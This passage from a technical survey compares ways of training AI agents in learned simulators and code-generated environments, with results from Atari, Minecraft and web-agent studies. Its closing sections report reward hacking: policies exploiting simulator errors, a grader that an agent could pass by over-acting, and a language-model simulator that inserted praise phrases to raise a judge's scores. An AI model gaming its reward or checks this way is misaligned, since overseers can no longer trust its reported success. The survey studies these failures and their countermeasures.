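Ding and colleagues conclude that a general language model isn't a reliable enough simulator, and the OpenClaw experiment also suggests this. Yet Simia used o4-mini as its simulator without fine-tuning. The simulation was easier in some respects, since a tool's reply is shorter than a web page and the prompt specified its format. Li and colleagues' result shows that a general model can be good enough for office tasks, but they didn't train an agent in a specialised simulator for comparison, so a specialised one might still be better.

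Special training of the simulator isn't always enough either. Qwen-AgentWorld-397B had learned from millions of trajectories, but agents trained in it made no progress on Tool Decathlon until the simulator's prompt contained detailed instructions. Testing trained and untrained simulators, each with both sparse and detailed prompts, could show whether a good description of the environment can replace some of the training.

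In DreamGym, when there were few recordings from the target environment, a simulator already trained on many web pages produced better WebArena agents than one based on an ordinary Llama model. The advantage shrank as the number of recordings grew, so training on the target environment partly made up for the lack of broader web knowledge.

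## Training experiments: agents trained inside learned games

Video games have a built-in score, whereas most text simulators rely on a judge to decide whether the agent succeeded, and the judge can be wrong. Researchers can also test an agent in the real game as often as they like. Games have the longest series of comparable results, because agents practised inside learned versions of them years before language models could simulate a shop.

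### Training on generated frames

Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, limited an agent to about 100,000 actions in each real game, or roughly two hours of play. Good Atari agents at the time often needed tens or hundreds of millions. Their method, SimPLe, is a version of the Dyna loop:

1. The agent plays the real game, at first at random, while the system records frames, actions and rewards.
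2. A neural network learns to predict the next frame and the reward from the last four frames and the action.
3. PPO trains the policy on predicted frames. Each rollout starts from a recorded moment of the real game and typically lasts 50 steps.
4. The updated policy plays the real game for another 6,400 actions, and the process returns to step 2.

Over fifteen rounds, the agent took 102,400 actions in the real game and 15.2 million in the learned one, or about 148 learned-game actions for each real one. The agent holds each action for four frames, so a 50-step rollout covers only about 3.3 seconds of play. At the last step, the system adds an estimate of the rewards that would come later.

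Rollouts of 25 steps worked about as well, and rollouts of 100 steps slightly worse. On Seaquest, the agent did much worse with 1,000-step rollouts that didn't start from random recorded moments. DynaWeb's agents also did best with short rollouts, although a single step on the web can replace a whole page.

Practice in SimPLe's learned simulator helped mainly when real experience was very scarce. PPO trained in the real game caught up with SimPLe at 500,000 actions. In Kaiser and colleagues' comparison, Rainbow, an agent that learns only in the real game, needed at least twice as many real actions to match SimPLe on more than half of the 26 games. But they had tuned Rainbow for a million steps. When other researchers tuned it for a small number of steps, each method did better on 13 games.

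### Dreamer: training on internal states

Most of a game frame has no bearing on the next move, so drawing all of it for every imagined step is wasteful. Dreamer, a series of agents that began soon after SimPLe, trains its policy on a compressed internal state instead. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its simulator has four parts:

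1. An encoder compresses each real frame $x_t$ into a small set of discrete codes $z_t$.
2. A recurrent network keeps a running summary $h_t$ of what came before.
3. A predictor guesses the current codes from the summary alone, without access to the frame.
4. Further networks use the summary and the codes to predict the reward, whether the game continues, and the frame itself.

In symbols, the first three are

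$$z_t \sim q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad h_t = f_\phi(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p_\phi(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t).$$

Training on recorded play brings the guess $\hat{z}_t$ closer to $z_t$, the codes from the real frame. During imagination there is no real frame, so the system uses $\hat{z}_t$ instead. The policy picks an action from the summary and the guessed codes, and the recurrent network then computes the next summary, all without generating an image.

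If the codes ignored the screen, they would be perfectly predictable but useless. Dreamer prevents this by also training the codes to reconstruct the frame, and by ceasing to train them to be more predictable once the predictions of them are close enough.

Each imagined sequence lasts 16 steps, after which a second network, the critic, estimates the remaining return. Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, so the agent relies heavily on the critic. Short sequences limit how much the simulator's errors can build up, but the critic's estimates can also be wrong.

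According to the survey *Video Generation Models as World Models* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the main advantage of imagining in a compact state is that it takes less computation. But a person can watch generated frames and notice a mistake, and an agent built for the real game can use them without modification.

DreamerV3 used the same settings on more than 150 tasks. In tests on 14 of them, Hafner and colleagues found that its performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct the input, and less on learning to predict rewards and values. According to the theory of value equivalence, a model can safely leave out anything that doesn't affect the return. But rewards are often too rare to teach a network which details it can leave out, which may be why reconstructing the whole input works better in practice.

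The best-known test was finding a diamond in Minecraft, a game that generates a new world of blocks each time. The player has to work through a sequence of 12 items, gathering materials and making tools, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent found diamonds within 100 million steps of live play, without human recordings, and none of the agents compared with it found any. The set-up made the task easier by giving DreamerV3 its inventory as data, letting it craft items with a single command, and not requiring it to hold down a key for a long time to break a block.

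### Details that change the reward

Compression can discard small details that matter. In *Diffusion for World Modeling*, Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) returned to generating frames. Their simulator, DIAMOND, uses a diffusion model to draw each frame in three denoising steps, and a separate network predicts the reward and when the game ends. Like SimPLe, DIAMOND alternates between real play and practice in the simulator. It uses 100,000 real actions per game.

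Researchers compare Atari agents by a human-normalised score,

$$\frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random play}}{\text{human score} - \text{random play}},$$

which is 0 for random play and 1 for a human player. Alonso and colleagues compiled these results for agents trained entirely in a simulator:

| Agent | Average over 26 games | Average over the middle half | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
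| SimPLe (2019) | 0.33 | 0.13 | 1 |
| IRIS (2023) | 1.05 | 0.50 | 10 |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | 1.10 | 0.50 | 9 |
| STORM (2023) | 1.27 | 0.64 | 10 |
| DIAMOND (2024) | 1.46 | 0.64 | 11 |

IRIS turns each frame into a list of discrete tokens, and STORM is a variant of DreamerV3. DIAMOND has the highest overall average, but more than half of its total comes from Boxing, Krull, Breakout and Crazy Climber. When only the middle half of results is counted, it ties with STORM. On Bank Heist, DIAMOND scored 20 points and DreamerV3 scored 649. The best agents on this benchmark, BBF and EfficientZero, are not in the table because they don't train entirely inside a simulator.

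To see what the better pictures contributed, Alonso and colleagues trained the simulators of IRIS and DIAMOND on the same recordings of expert play. In Asterix, where the player should collect rewards and avoid enemies, the frames from IRIS showed an enemy turning into a reward, back into an enemy, and into a reward again. Its frames also showed inconsistent changes in the bricks and score in Breakout, and in the small blue dots that give points in Road Runner. DIAMOND's frames had none of these faults, and its displayed score in Breakout rose by the correct 7 points for each red brick.

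These errors cover only a few pixels, but an agent can't learn to avoid enemies that keep turning into rewards. The agents' scores in the real games fit this explanation. DIAMOND scored higher than IRIS in Asterix (3,699 against 854), Breakout (133 against 84) and Road Runner (20,673 against 9,615). The two agents learn in similar ways, so the difference probably comes from the simulators. This is some of the most direct evidence that a particular kind of fidelity affects transfer, though it comes from three games chosen because the errors were visible there.

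Kaiser and colleagues had met the same problem in SimPLe. In Pong, the background covers most of the screen and dominated the training loss, although the ball matters far more. They stopped counting a pixel's error once the network gave the correct colour a probability above 97%, so training concentrated on the pixels it still predicted poorly. This was crucial for predicting rewards correctly. A web simulator could use the same method to train less on text it already predicts well, such as copied menus.

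### Dreamer 4: Minecraft from recordings alone

SimPLe, DreamerV3 and DIAMOND all kept playing the real game during training, which made it possible to correct simulator errors that the agent had found. Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned Minecraft entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It entered the real game only for testing, so its simulator could not be corrected in this way.

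The recordings contain video at 20 frames per second, the players' mouse and keyboard actions, and a log of events such as picking up an item. Training had three phases. In the first, a network learned to compress the frames and predict the next compressed frame from the past ones and the action. In the second, the network also learned to predict the human player's actions and the rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore. The correct rewards came from the event log, so this phase needed no judge. In the third, the policy trained on sequences that the network generated from recorded moments, using rewards that the network predicted.

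Hafner and colleagues designed the frame predictor to avoid optimistic predictions, the same fault that Xiao and colleagues found in WebWorld. The policy and the reward predictor received the current task, but the frame predictor did not, so it couldn't show success just because the agent was attempting that task. It also learned from ordinary play, and not from the extra recordings in which the player completes a task.

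Dreamer 4 also keeps its policy close to a frozen copy that imitates the human players. Its objective is roughly the imagined return minus a penalty for departing from that copy, which discourages actions for which the recordings provide little data. Each update depends only on whether an action did better or worse than expected, not by how much, so a single wildly overrated outcome can't dominate it. Frequent errors could still affect what the agent learns.

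For the test, each agent played 1,000 one-hour episodes in the real game, each starting in a new random world with an empty inventory. The agent saw only the screen image and had to craft items by using the mouse in the game's menus. Dreamer 4 also received a fixed list of subtasks, beginning with ten logs and twenty planks and ending with diamonds.

Hafner and colleagues compared it with four other agents that learned only from recordings. VPT, an earlier agent from OpenAI, imitates 270,000 hours of YouTube videos for which a model inferred the players' actions. A second agent learned from scratch to imitate the actions in Dreamer 4's recordings. The third did the same but started from Gemma 3, a general vision-language model from Google. The fourth was Dreamer 4 itself after its second phase, before any practice in imagination. The success rates for the items that lead up to a diamond,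 in percent, were:

| Item obtained | VPT | Imitation from scratch | Imitation with Gemma 3 | Dreamer 4 before imagined practice | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
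| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |

Only the full Dreamer 4 found a diamond, in seven of its thousand episodes. The iron pickaxe results are better evidence that imagined practice helps. It raised the success rate for that item by 12 percentage points, more than six times the standard error, and cut the average time to obtain it in successful episodes from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. It did not raise the success rate for the first few items, because the agent already obtained them almost every time.

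### What the ablations separate

Practice in the simulator accounts for less than half of the improvement over imitation alone. For the iron pickaxe, learning to predict the game before learning to imitate raised success from 0.6% to 16.9%, and practice in the simulator then raised it to 29.0%. Prediction training also helped the agent more than starting from Gemma 3, which had learned from much more data. In the SPA experiments on FrozenLake, training an agent to predict its environment was also more useful than reinforcement learning alone.

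The list of subtasks mattered at least as much. Before imagined practice, the agent made a stone pickaxe in 89.4% of episodes when it was given its current subtask and in 38.4% when it wasn't. For the iron pickaxe, the rates were 16.9% and 0.1%. Someone who knew the steps to get diamonds wrote the list by hand, so Dreamer 4 only had to learn how to carry out each one.

VPT had no list of subtasks, so the paper's comparison with it is somewhat unfair. The version without subtasks is a better match, and it still made a stone pickaxe in 38.4% of episodes, while VPT never made one. VPT eventually obtained diamonds, but only after 194,000 hours of live practice.

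Hafner and colleagues also tested the simulator itself by having a person play inside it. The player tried 16 tasks, such as building a wall, riding a boat, and looking away from an object and back. The player completed 14 of them in Dreamer 4's simulator and five in the larger version of Oasis, the Minecraft imitation described earlier. When the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures that the player had not built. The test shows that Dreamer 4's simulator is more faithful to the game, but nobody trained an agent in Oasis for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the agent's success depends on that.

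Recorded actions are much scarcer than video, so Hafner and colleagues tested how many hours of them the simulator needs. When trained on all the video but only 100 hours of actions, it achieved 85% of the improvement in PSNR that it gained from the full set of actions. It could also predict the effects of actions in the Nether and the End, two regions of the game for which it had seen video but no action records, achieving 76% of the full improvement there. These results measure only prediction, because the group trained its Minecraft agent with the full set of actions.

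### Agents in worlds made from a prompt

Dreamer 4 can practise only the game it has recordings of. Genie generates worlds from prompts, which could give an agent much more variety. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) reports that Jack Parker-Holder, one of Genie 3's lead developers, hopes for a "Move 37 moment" for agents that act in physical surroundings. The phrase refers to an original move by the Go program AlphaGo.

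Published accounts of agents in Genie worlds are mostly about testing. Google DeepMind had its SIMA agent follow instructions in worlds that Genie 2 made from a single image, and described these as evaluation tasks that SIMA had not met in training. It later gave SIMA goals in Genie 3 worlds. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* presents Genie 3 as a way to measure agents' performance and find their weaknesses.

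SIMA 2 followed in November 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it is built on Google's Gemini models and can solve problems in unfamiliar 3D worlds. Blockchain News' *SIMA 2 and Genie 3* relays an announcement that Google DeepMind evaluated SIMA 2 in worlds from Genie 3. The robotics experiment with Genie 4 described earlier used the simulator for planning, which also differs from training a policy in it.

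Generated worlds are useful for testing whether an agent can cope with unfamiliar surroundings, but failures there are hard to interpret. If SIMA 2 walks up to a door and it stays shut, the agent may have done something wrong, or Genie may have failed to simulate the effect of a correct action. In an ordinary game, the code determines whether the door opens. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that plausible footage may still fail to realise an intended action.

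To measure transfer, researchers would record an agent's scores in several ordinary games, train it in Genie worlds and test it in the same games again. They would also need a second agent given the same amount of practice in ordinary games. Transfer is not guaranteed. NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* quotes the games researcher Julian Togelius, who found SIMA 2 interesting partly because earlier attempts to train one system on many games had not succeeded.

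A demonstration with a human player is even weaker evidence that a simulator is useful for training agents. Alonso and colleagues fitted a larger version of DIAMOND's simulator to 87 hours of the shooting game Counter-Strike, and people could play in it for hundreds of steps, but no agent was trained in it. The simulator let players jump again in mid-air, because the recordings contained too few such attempts for it to learn that the game ignores them. A human player might not mind this error, but an agent rewarded for reaching a rooftop could learn to get there by jumping repeatedly in mid-air.

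### From games to websites and software

The Minecraft test is more convincing than most web tests because it was large and hard to pass by memorization. It used a thousand one-hour episodes, which would be impractical on a live shopping site. Each episode took place in a new world, so an agent could not succeed by repeating recorded mouse movements, a method that matched a frontier model on OSWorld. Memorization is easier in Atari games, which respond the same way every time. Kaiser and colleagues therefore repeated their training with a version that sometimes ignores a new action and repeats the previous one, and most results were similar.

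The Atari results are weak evidence about web systems such as DynaWeb, whose simulator stays fixed while the policy trains. SimPLe and DIAMOND made new recordings in the real game after each round, which would probably have exposed any error a policy had learned to exploit. Dreamer 4 is the closer comparison, but it had about 183 million frames of a single game with one set of rules, while WebWorld's 425,000 collected trajectories cover a great many sites, each with its own rules.

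Invented details are also less of a problem in Minecraft than on a shopping site. The real game generates its terrain at random, so a cave that exists only in the simulator is still reasonable practice for finding caves. But an agent that relies on an invented price or delivery date will fail its shopping task.

The inventory, which lists what the player owns, is the part of Minecraft most like ordinary software. In Dreamer 4's simulator, inventory items were sometimes unclear or changed over time. The simulator's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, which is often enough for chopping a tree that stays in view. An agent that fills a shopping cart and then spends a minute comparing delivery options needs the cart to stay the same throughout.

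Web agents also have a wider range of possible actions than Dreamer 4, which chooses among 23 keys and 121 mouse movements. The recordings contain most of Dreamer 4's actions many times. A web agent can type any search query or message, so even a very large collection of recordings will contain few of the exact actions it tries.

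## Comparison with environments generated as program code

A language model can also write an online shop once, as software that keeps the cart in a database, instead of predicting each page. The result, called an executable environment, is still synthetic and may differ from any real shop, but ordinary code computes every response.

### From a list of names to working applications

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, built 1,000 such environments with a pipeline called AWM. It starts from 100 popular domain names, and GPT-5 then generates each part in turn:

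1. Scenarios: descriptions of applications that store data, such as shops and travel services.
2. Tasks: ten things a user might want done in each application.
3. Database: the tables these tasks need, with sample records that make every task possible from the start.
4. Interface: a list of tools, then Python code that reads or changes the database when an agent calls one.
5. Checks: code for each task that compares the database before and after the agent's attempt.

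The pipeline runs each component and returns any error message to GPT-5 for correction. The average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code, and a hundred environments cost about $57 to generate. Because the pipeline generates the tasks first, the database and tools contain little that the tasks don't require. An agent that departs from the expected steps will find much less than in a real shop.

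*Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, describes a pipeline that fills its databases with data from the web rather than invented records. A research agent searches for structured data on a theme, and a coding agent writes tools for it. The pipeline produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. Each tool had to pass more than half of its tests, so some tools with known faults could remain.

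The pipeline creates tasks in two ways. In the first, a language model marks which tools depend on each other, and a program takes a random walk through them, favouring strong dependencies. For example, the walk might select a tool that creates an order and then one that looks up its details. The program runs this sequence of tools to get the correct answer, and a language model turns the sequence into a user's request without naming the tools. In the second, a model writes a request, a Python script that solves it and another script that checks the result. An agent then attempts each task five times, and the pipeline keeps the task if at least two attempts succeed. This removes broken tasks, but also valid ones that are too hard for the agent.

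An 8-billion-parameter agent scored 61.8% on τ²-Bench, 51.4% on BFCL V4 and 8.9% on MCPMark after fine-tuning on 40,000 demonstrations from a stronger model and reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks. According to the abstract, the trained agents consistently outperform strong proprietary models, but GPT-5.2 scored 53.1% on MCPMark.

### Echoverse

AWM and Agent-World produce tools that an agent calls by name. In *Echoverse*, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues built twelve web applications that an agent operates by clicking and typing. Ten imitate whole kinds of software, such as email, banking and holiday lodging. The other two each give practice with a single control, a date picker in one and a set of nested filters in the other, in many different designs.

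Each application begins as a few hand-written examples of what users should be able to do. Coding agents expand these into a specification and a list of checkable claims about the application's pages and data, then write the application. Other agents test every claim by using the interface and reading the database. Once at least 95% of the claims hold and no serious fault remains, the agents write tasks about existing records. They read the source code to check that each task is possible, so they can keep tasks that no model has solved yet.

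The reference answer comes from a database query. If a task requires a change, the grader compares the database at the start, $D_0$, with the database at the end, $D_T$. Roughly, the reward is

$$r = \mathbf{1}\left[\Delta^* \subseteq \text{diff}(D_0, D_T)\right],$$

where $\Delta^*$ is the required change. A language model makes the final comparison, so that "$288" can match $287.62, but it sees neither the screenshots nor the agent's account of its actions.

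Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 21,009 trajectories in which GPT-5.4 had completed the tasks. They report that Qwen3.5-9B's average success rate across fourteen tests rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. Twelve of the tests use applications or control designs from training, and on those the average rose from about 35% to 67%. On the other two, which have unfamiliar designs, it rose from 48% to 68%.

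Training included no data from live websites, and gains there were much smaller. With a hosted browser that avoids most bot blocking, success rose from 66.5% to 71.5% on WebVoyager and from 40.5% to 43.4% on Online-Mind2Web, another set of tasks on public sites. If the WebVoyager runs covered all 643 tasks, the gain there is about twice its standard error. Pandya and colleagues attribute the small gains to the fact that these benchmarks mostly involve finding public information, while Echoverse mostly trains agents to make changes on pages that require a login.

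The applications improved along with the model. When the model fails a task, agents first investigate whether the application, the task or the grader was at fault. In the lodging application, a faulty guest counter had blocked many bookings. Repairing it raised the share of affected bookings that could be completed from 48% to 78%. Over two rounds of such repairs, the success rate of a model trained on this application rose from 16.2% to 38.5%. But each version of the model was evaluated on the tests for its own version of the application, so some of the rise may come from better tests.

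Pandya and colleagues also continued training the 9-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning in five of the applications. Its score on 125 held-out tasks rose from 58.8% to 68.0%, a gain of about 11 tasks. The reward combined the database check with a judge's verdict on whether each action had an effect.

### How generated programs go wrong

A program that stores the cart in a database can still have bugs elsewhere. Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 AWM environments. The models reported bugs in 74% and 83% of them, and judged 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible to complete. In EnvScaler, the earlier collection that supplied the environments for EnvSimBench, the models judged about half of the tasks impossible. EnvSimBench takes its correct answers from the behavior of EnvScaler's programs, so those answers may differ from what real software would do.

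Some bugs in generated code block an agent that is acting correctly. Reinforcement learning then penalises correct behaviour, and the agent may learn to avoid a useful button because it was broken in training. Other bugs let the agent succeed through actions that should fail. For example, if the code for placing an order never checks for payment, the agent can skip payment and the program will still add a row to the orders table. A grader that checks the database will correctly find the row and give the reward, even though a real shop would not have accepted the order.

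An agent can exploit such a bug just as it can exploit a false order confirmation in a learned simulator. The bug may be easier to learn to exploit, because the program responds the same way every time. It is also easier to fix, since a developer can reproduce it and correct the code, while retraining a simulator might leave the error in place or introduce others.

Graders can have gaps too. Echoverse's grader ignores changes beyond the required one, so that an agent isn't penalised for also starring an email it marked as read. But this means an agent asked to mark one email as read could pass by marking all of them.

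An application can also be too simple. For two live sites, Allrecipes and Hugging Face, Pandya and colleagues trained one model on short, separate tasks and another on longer tasks in which early actions affect later ones. On Hugging Face, success stayed at 48% with the short tasks and rose to 65% with the longer ones. On Allrecipes, it fell from 80% to 75% with the short tasks and rose to 85% with the longer ones. Microsoft's *Echoverse* blog post presents depth as the only difference between the two training sets, but the technical report describes them only as comparable in size. Each site was tested with a few dozen tasks, so the fall on Allrecipes amounts to about two tasks, which is weak evidence that training on a shallow application is worse than no training.

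### Code and simulation with the same tasks

Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with reinforcement learning in AWM's code environments, and trained others with GPT-5 simulating the environment, using the same tasks and tools. They also repeated the training in code environments with different rewards. They tested the agents on BFCLv3, which covers many kinds of tool call, τ²-Bench, and MCP-Universe, which uses real online services. Averaged over the three sizes, the scores were:

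| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-Bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 26.3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 as simulator | 58.6 | 25.5 | 7.6 |
| Code; judge reads the interaction only | 57.6 | 24.4 | 9.3 |
| Code; automatic check only | 60.2 | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| Code; judge also receives the results of the database check | 66.9 | 31.7 | 10.1 |

With the full reward, agents trained in the code environments scored higher than those trained in the simulator on every test at every model size. The gaps on MCP-Universe are small. The percentages are consistent with a test of 179 tasks, which would make the two smaller gaps one task and three tasks.

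Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage to more consistent state, but their other results suggest that the reward matters more. When the judge read only the interaction, agents trained in code environments did slightly worse on BFCLv3 and τ²-Bench than agents trained in the simulator, so consistent state alone brought little benefit. The large gains appeared only when a judge could also use the results of the database check. That check alone was too rigid, because faults in the environment could make it reject good work.

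This comparison isn't fully equal. The simulator had no database for a checker to inspect, so its agents presumably trained with a weaker reward. GPT-5 is also a general model, and in the Qwen Team's experiments a specialised simulator produced better agents than a general one. A fairer trial would give a specialised simulator the same starting records as the program. After each simulated attempt, the researchers could replay the agent's tool calls in the program and use its database to decide the reward. Both groups of agents would then have the same tasks and grader and differ only in the responses they saw during an attempt. Several training runs per group would show how much of the difference was chance.

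The trial should also report results at equal spending. One AWM training step runs 1,024 attempts of up to 20 turns, so a simulator may need more than 20,000 model calls, while the program needs none. The judge adds one call per attempt, which costs about $1.80 in total per training step.

### An engine for the facts and a video model for the picture

A game can combine the two approaches. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable World Model*, use ordinary code to keep track of the game and a video model to draw it:

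1. The user supplies a picture and describes the game in words.
2. A detector finds the characters and objects in the picture and places a three-dimensional box around each.
3. A coding agent writes the rules, such as how much health a shot removes, and gives each character its starting values.
4. When the player acts, a small engine applies the rules and updates the stored positions and values.
5. A program projects the boxes into the camera's view, labelled with who or what each one contains and which way it is moving.
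6. The video model draws the scene to match these labelled boxes.

An enemy behind the camera keeps its position and health because the engine stores them. The video model adds details the boxes leave out, such as faces, clothing and the way a body falls. In other systems, including StatePlay and MASS, a neural network updates the stored state, so mistakes can still build up in it.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the picture matched the stored state in 50 short combat clips. The number of living characters on screen was correct in 94% of sampled frames, compared with 41% and 32% for two ordinary video simulators. After a character died in the engine, a dead character appeared on screen in 98% of cases, compared with 8% and 58%. The second measure is lenient because it counts any dead character, even the wrong one. The two video simulators received each event only as a text prompt because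 they can't use boxes.

No agent trained in this system. If one did, its reward could come from the engine's stored values, so no judge would have to interpret the picture. But the 6% of frames that show the wrong count would still contradict those values.

### How the three approaches compare

| | Learned simulator | Generated program | Engine with video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of state | Depends on the model's input and memory | Exact, unless the code has a bug | Exact in the engine; the picture may differ |
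| Breadth | Anything the model can plausibly predict | Applications whose rules code can express | Games whose rules code can express |
| Cost per step | At least one model call | Very little computation | Very little for the rules, plus video generation |
| Reward | Usually a judge reading predicted pages | Database check, often with a judge | Engine's stored values |
| Typical flaws | Invented or forgotten facts, which may vary between attempts | Repeatable bugs, missing features and gaps in the grader | Wrong rules, and pictures that contradict the state |

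The main argument for learned simulators over generated code is their breadth. *Qwen-AgentWorld* argues that generated code is impractical for environments such as search engines, where an agent can ask about almost anything. Agent-World partly addresses this by storing real web data in its databases, but each database covers one theme and can return only what the system's research agent collected.

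The variety of environments seems to matter for transfer. In AWM, training in only 10 environments made the agent much worse, while training in 100 improved it substantially and training in 526 improved it further. In Echoverse, increasing trajectories from 6,400 to about 20,000 in the same applications raised WebVoyager success only from 54.8% to 55.6%, whereas adding applications raised it further. Wang and colleagues' comparison doesn't test whether a learned simulator's breadth improves transfer, because their simulator had to imitate the same tools as the code.

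## Recorded cases of agents exploiting a simulator

Errors in a learned simulator can vary from one attempt to the next, which makes exploitation harder to detect than in a simulator written as program code. The recorded cases differ mainly in the type of error the agent exploited. A simulator can predict an event that the real environment would never produce, attach a reward to the wrong action, or fail to distinguish the agent's text from other text.

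### The monsters that never fired

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent for a scenario in VizDoom, a version of DOOM made for AI research. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task. The training went as follows:

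1. An agent acting at random played 10,000 games, which the system recorded.
2. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers.
3. A recurrent network learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player would die, from the current numbers, the action and its own memory.
4. An evolutionary algorithm searched for a policy that survived as long as possible in this simulator. The policy was tiny, with 1,088 adjustable weights.
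5. The finished policy played the real game.

In early attempts, the policy found a way of moving that, in some rollouts, kept the simulated monsters from firing any fireballs. When a fireball began to form, the policy moved in a way that made it disappear. These tricks don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber argue that such a policy usually leads the simulator into situations unlike those in its training data, where its predictions are wrong.

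They reduced the problem by making the simulator more random. The recurrent network gives probabilities for several possible continuations, such as a monster firing or staying put, and a setting called temperature, $\tau$, changes those probabilities before the system picks one. The usual formula is

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

Suppose a monster has a 5% chance of firing in the next frame. A temperature of 0.5 reduces that to about 0.3%, and a temperature of 1.15 raises it to about 7%. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and tested them over 100 games each (the figures after ± give the spread):

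| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | | 210 ± 108 |

The very large gap in the first row isn't exploitation. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fire whatever the agent does, so almost any policy gets a nearly perfect score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* counts a case as exploitation only if the simulator and reality rank two policies in opposite orders, and a simulator that scores every policy alike ranks none above another. The second row is ambiguous because fireballs would also be much rarer at 0.50. Ha and Schmidhuber describe the vanishing fireballs without giving a temperature, so none of these gaps measures how much the agent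 gained from the trick.

Raising the temperature probably improved the agent's real score for two reasons. The added randomness made tricks less dependable, since the same movement no longer produced the same result every time, and it brought back the fireballs, so the agent could practise dodging them. The policy trained at a temperature of 1.15 beat the public leaderboard's best score of 820. At 1.30, the simulator was so difficult that the agent learned less. The simulated score fell with every increase in temperature, while the real score peaked at 1.15, so Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best setting only by playing the real game.

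Agents also exploit errors in hand-written physics code. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues in which the software let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter.

### Ten points for dancing

A simulator can also give the wrong reward while describing events plausibly. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, found an example in a text adventure called Detective. They used different prompts to make one language model act both as an agent with a record of its earlier attempts at the game and as a simulator of the game. They then trained a student to make the agent's decisions without that record.

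In one simulated rollout, the agent was in a closet and entered "dance" to try something silly. The simulator returned a message that the player can't dance there, then a notice that the score had gone up by ten points. The agent concluded that amusing actions earn points and tried "sing" next.

The simulator made the same kind of error as one that lets a shop confirm an unpaid order, but the agent had not learned to exploit it through training. The agent's weights stayed fixed during the rollout, and it drew a false conclusion from a single reply. The harm comes later, when the student learns from decisions based on that conclusion. In reinforcement learning, the ten points would reinforce "dance" directly. A simple program could catch this error by rejecting any reward for an action the simulator just refused.

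Gou and colleagues also compared students trained on different amounts of simulated play. On Detective, where the maximum score is 100, the untrained model scored 31.3. The student scored 82.9 after training on single decisions from recorded situations, with no simulated replies. It scored 71.8 when one simulated reply separated two decisions, and 42.7 with rollouts of up to 100 decisions. This decline is consistent with early errors misleading later decisions, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of false rewards. The pattern also didn't hold on Acorncourt, where the student did better with one simulated reply (53.6) than with none (34.9).

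### A simulator that praised its own output

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a case in which the simulator itself exploited a faulty reward. While training on a judge's scores, it learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised the score without making the prediction more accurate.

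The team took three countermeasures:

- Code checks supply part of the reward, and wording can't influence them.
- The judge's instructions separate output that has one correct form from output that can vary. The first kind has to match exactly, so praise inserted there earns nothing.
- Software extracts only the text marked as the prediction, so the judge never sees the simulator's reasoning or any praise in it.

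The third measure doesn't remove praise from the prediction, and the judge's opinion still decides the score for output that can vary. The Qwen Team doesn't report how often the praise appeared before or after these changes. Any remaining praise could mislead agents later trained in the simulator and the judges that reward them.

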